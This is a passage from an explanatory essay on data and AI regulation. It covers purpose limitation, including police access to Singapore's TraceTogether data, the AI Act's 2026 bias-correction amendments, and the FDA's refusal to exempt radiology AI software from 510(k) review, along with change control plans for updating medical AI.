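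Purpose limitation is meant to stop surveillance from spreading in small steps. Schnurr's retailer may have recorded attendance to pay people correctly, but the records then help to decide who gets promoted. Governments also reuse data for new purposes. In January 2021, Singapore's government confirmed that police could obtain data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing app, although a minister had earlier said the data were purely for contact tracing. People who had joined to help public health had no say in the change. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of serious crimes.

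Strict limits on data can also prevent useful corrections. Without information about ethnicity, an organisation can't easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, which is why Meta had to estimate users' race to correct its housing ads. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments made these corrections easier by extending the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

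### What the rules prevent and what they delay

Some developers consider the US rules too slow. In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had clearance for a similar product. It called current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The surgical society SAGES similarly warns in its white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

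The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA also argued that an earlier clearance doesn't show that a company is good at developing such software, and that it suggested change control plans instead.

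The disagreement is largely about whether monitoring after release could replace review beforehand. At present it probably couldn't. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because makers don't have to report one. But this gap also weakens the case for leaving software alone, since a locked model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change, and a review that delays an update keeps the worse version in use longer.

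A change plan is a good compromise for a new scanner, and the low number of plans suggests that makers could use them much more. Plans help less with a new purpose, which requires new studies. A company has little reason to pay for those studies if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

The rules can also favour keeping a poor label, because a maker that replaces the label in its authorised software may need a new submission, while one that keeps it generally does not. Makers could avoid some of the resulting delay by planning for a better label from the start. The FDA already recommends that a protocol explain how the maker will determine the reference standard, so a plan could name a replacement label and the tests it must pass, as long as the intended use stays the same.
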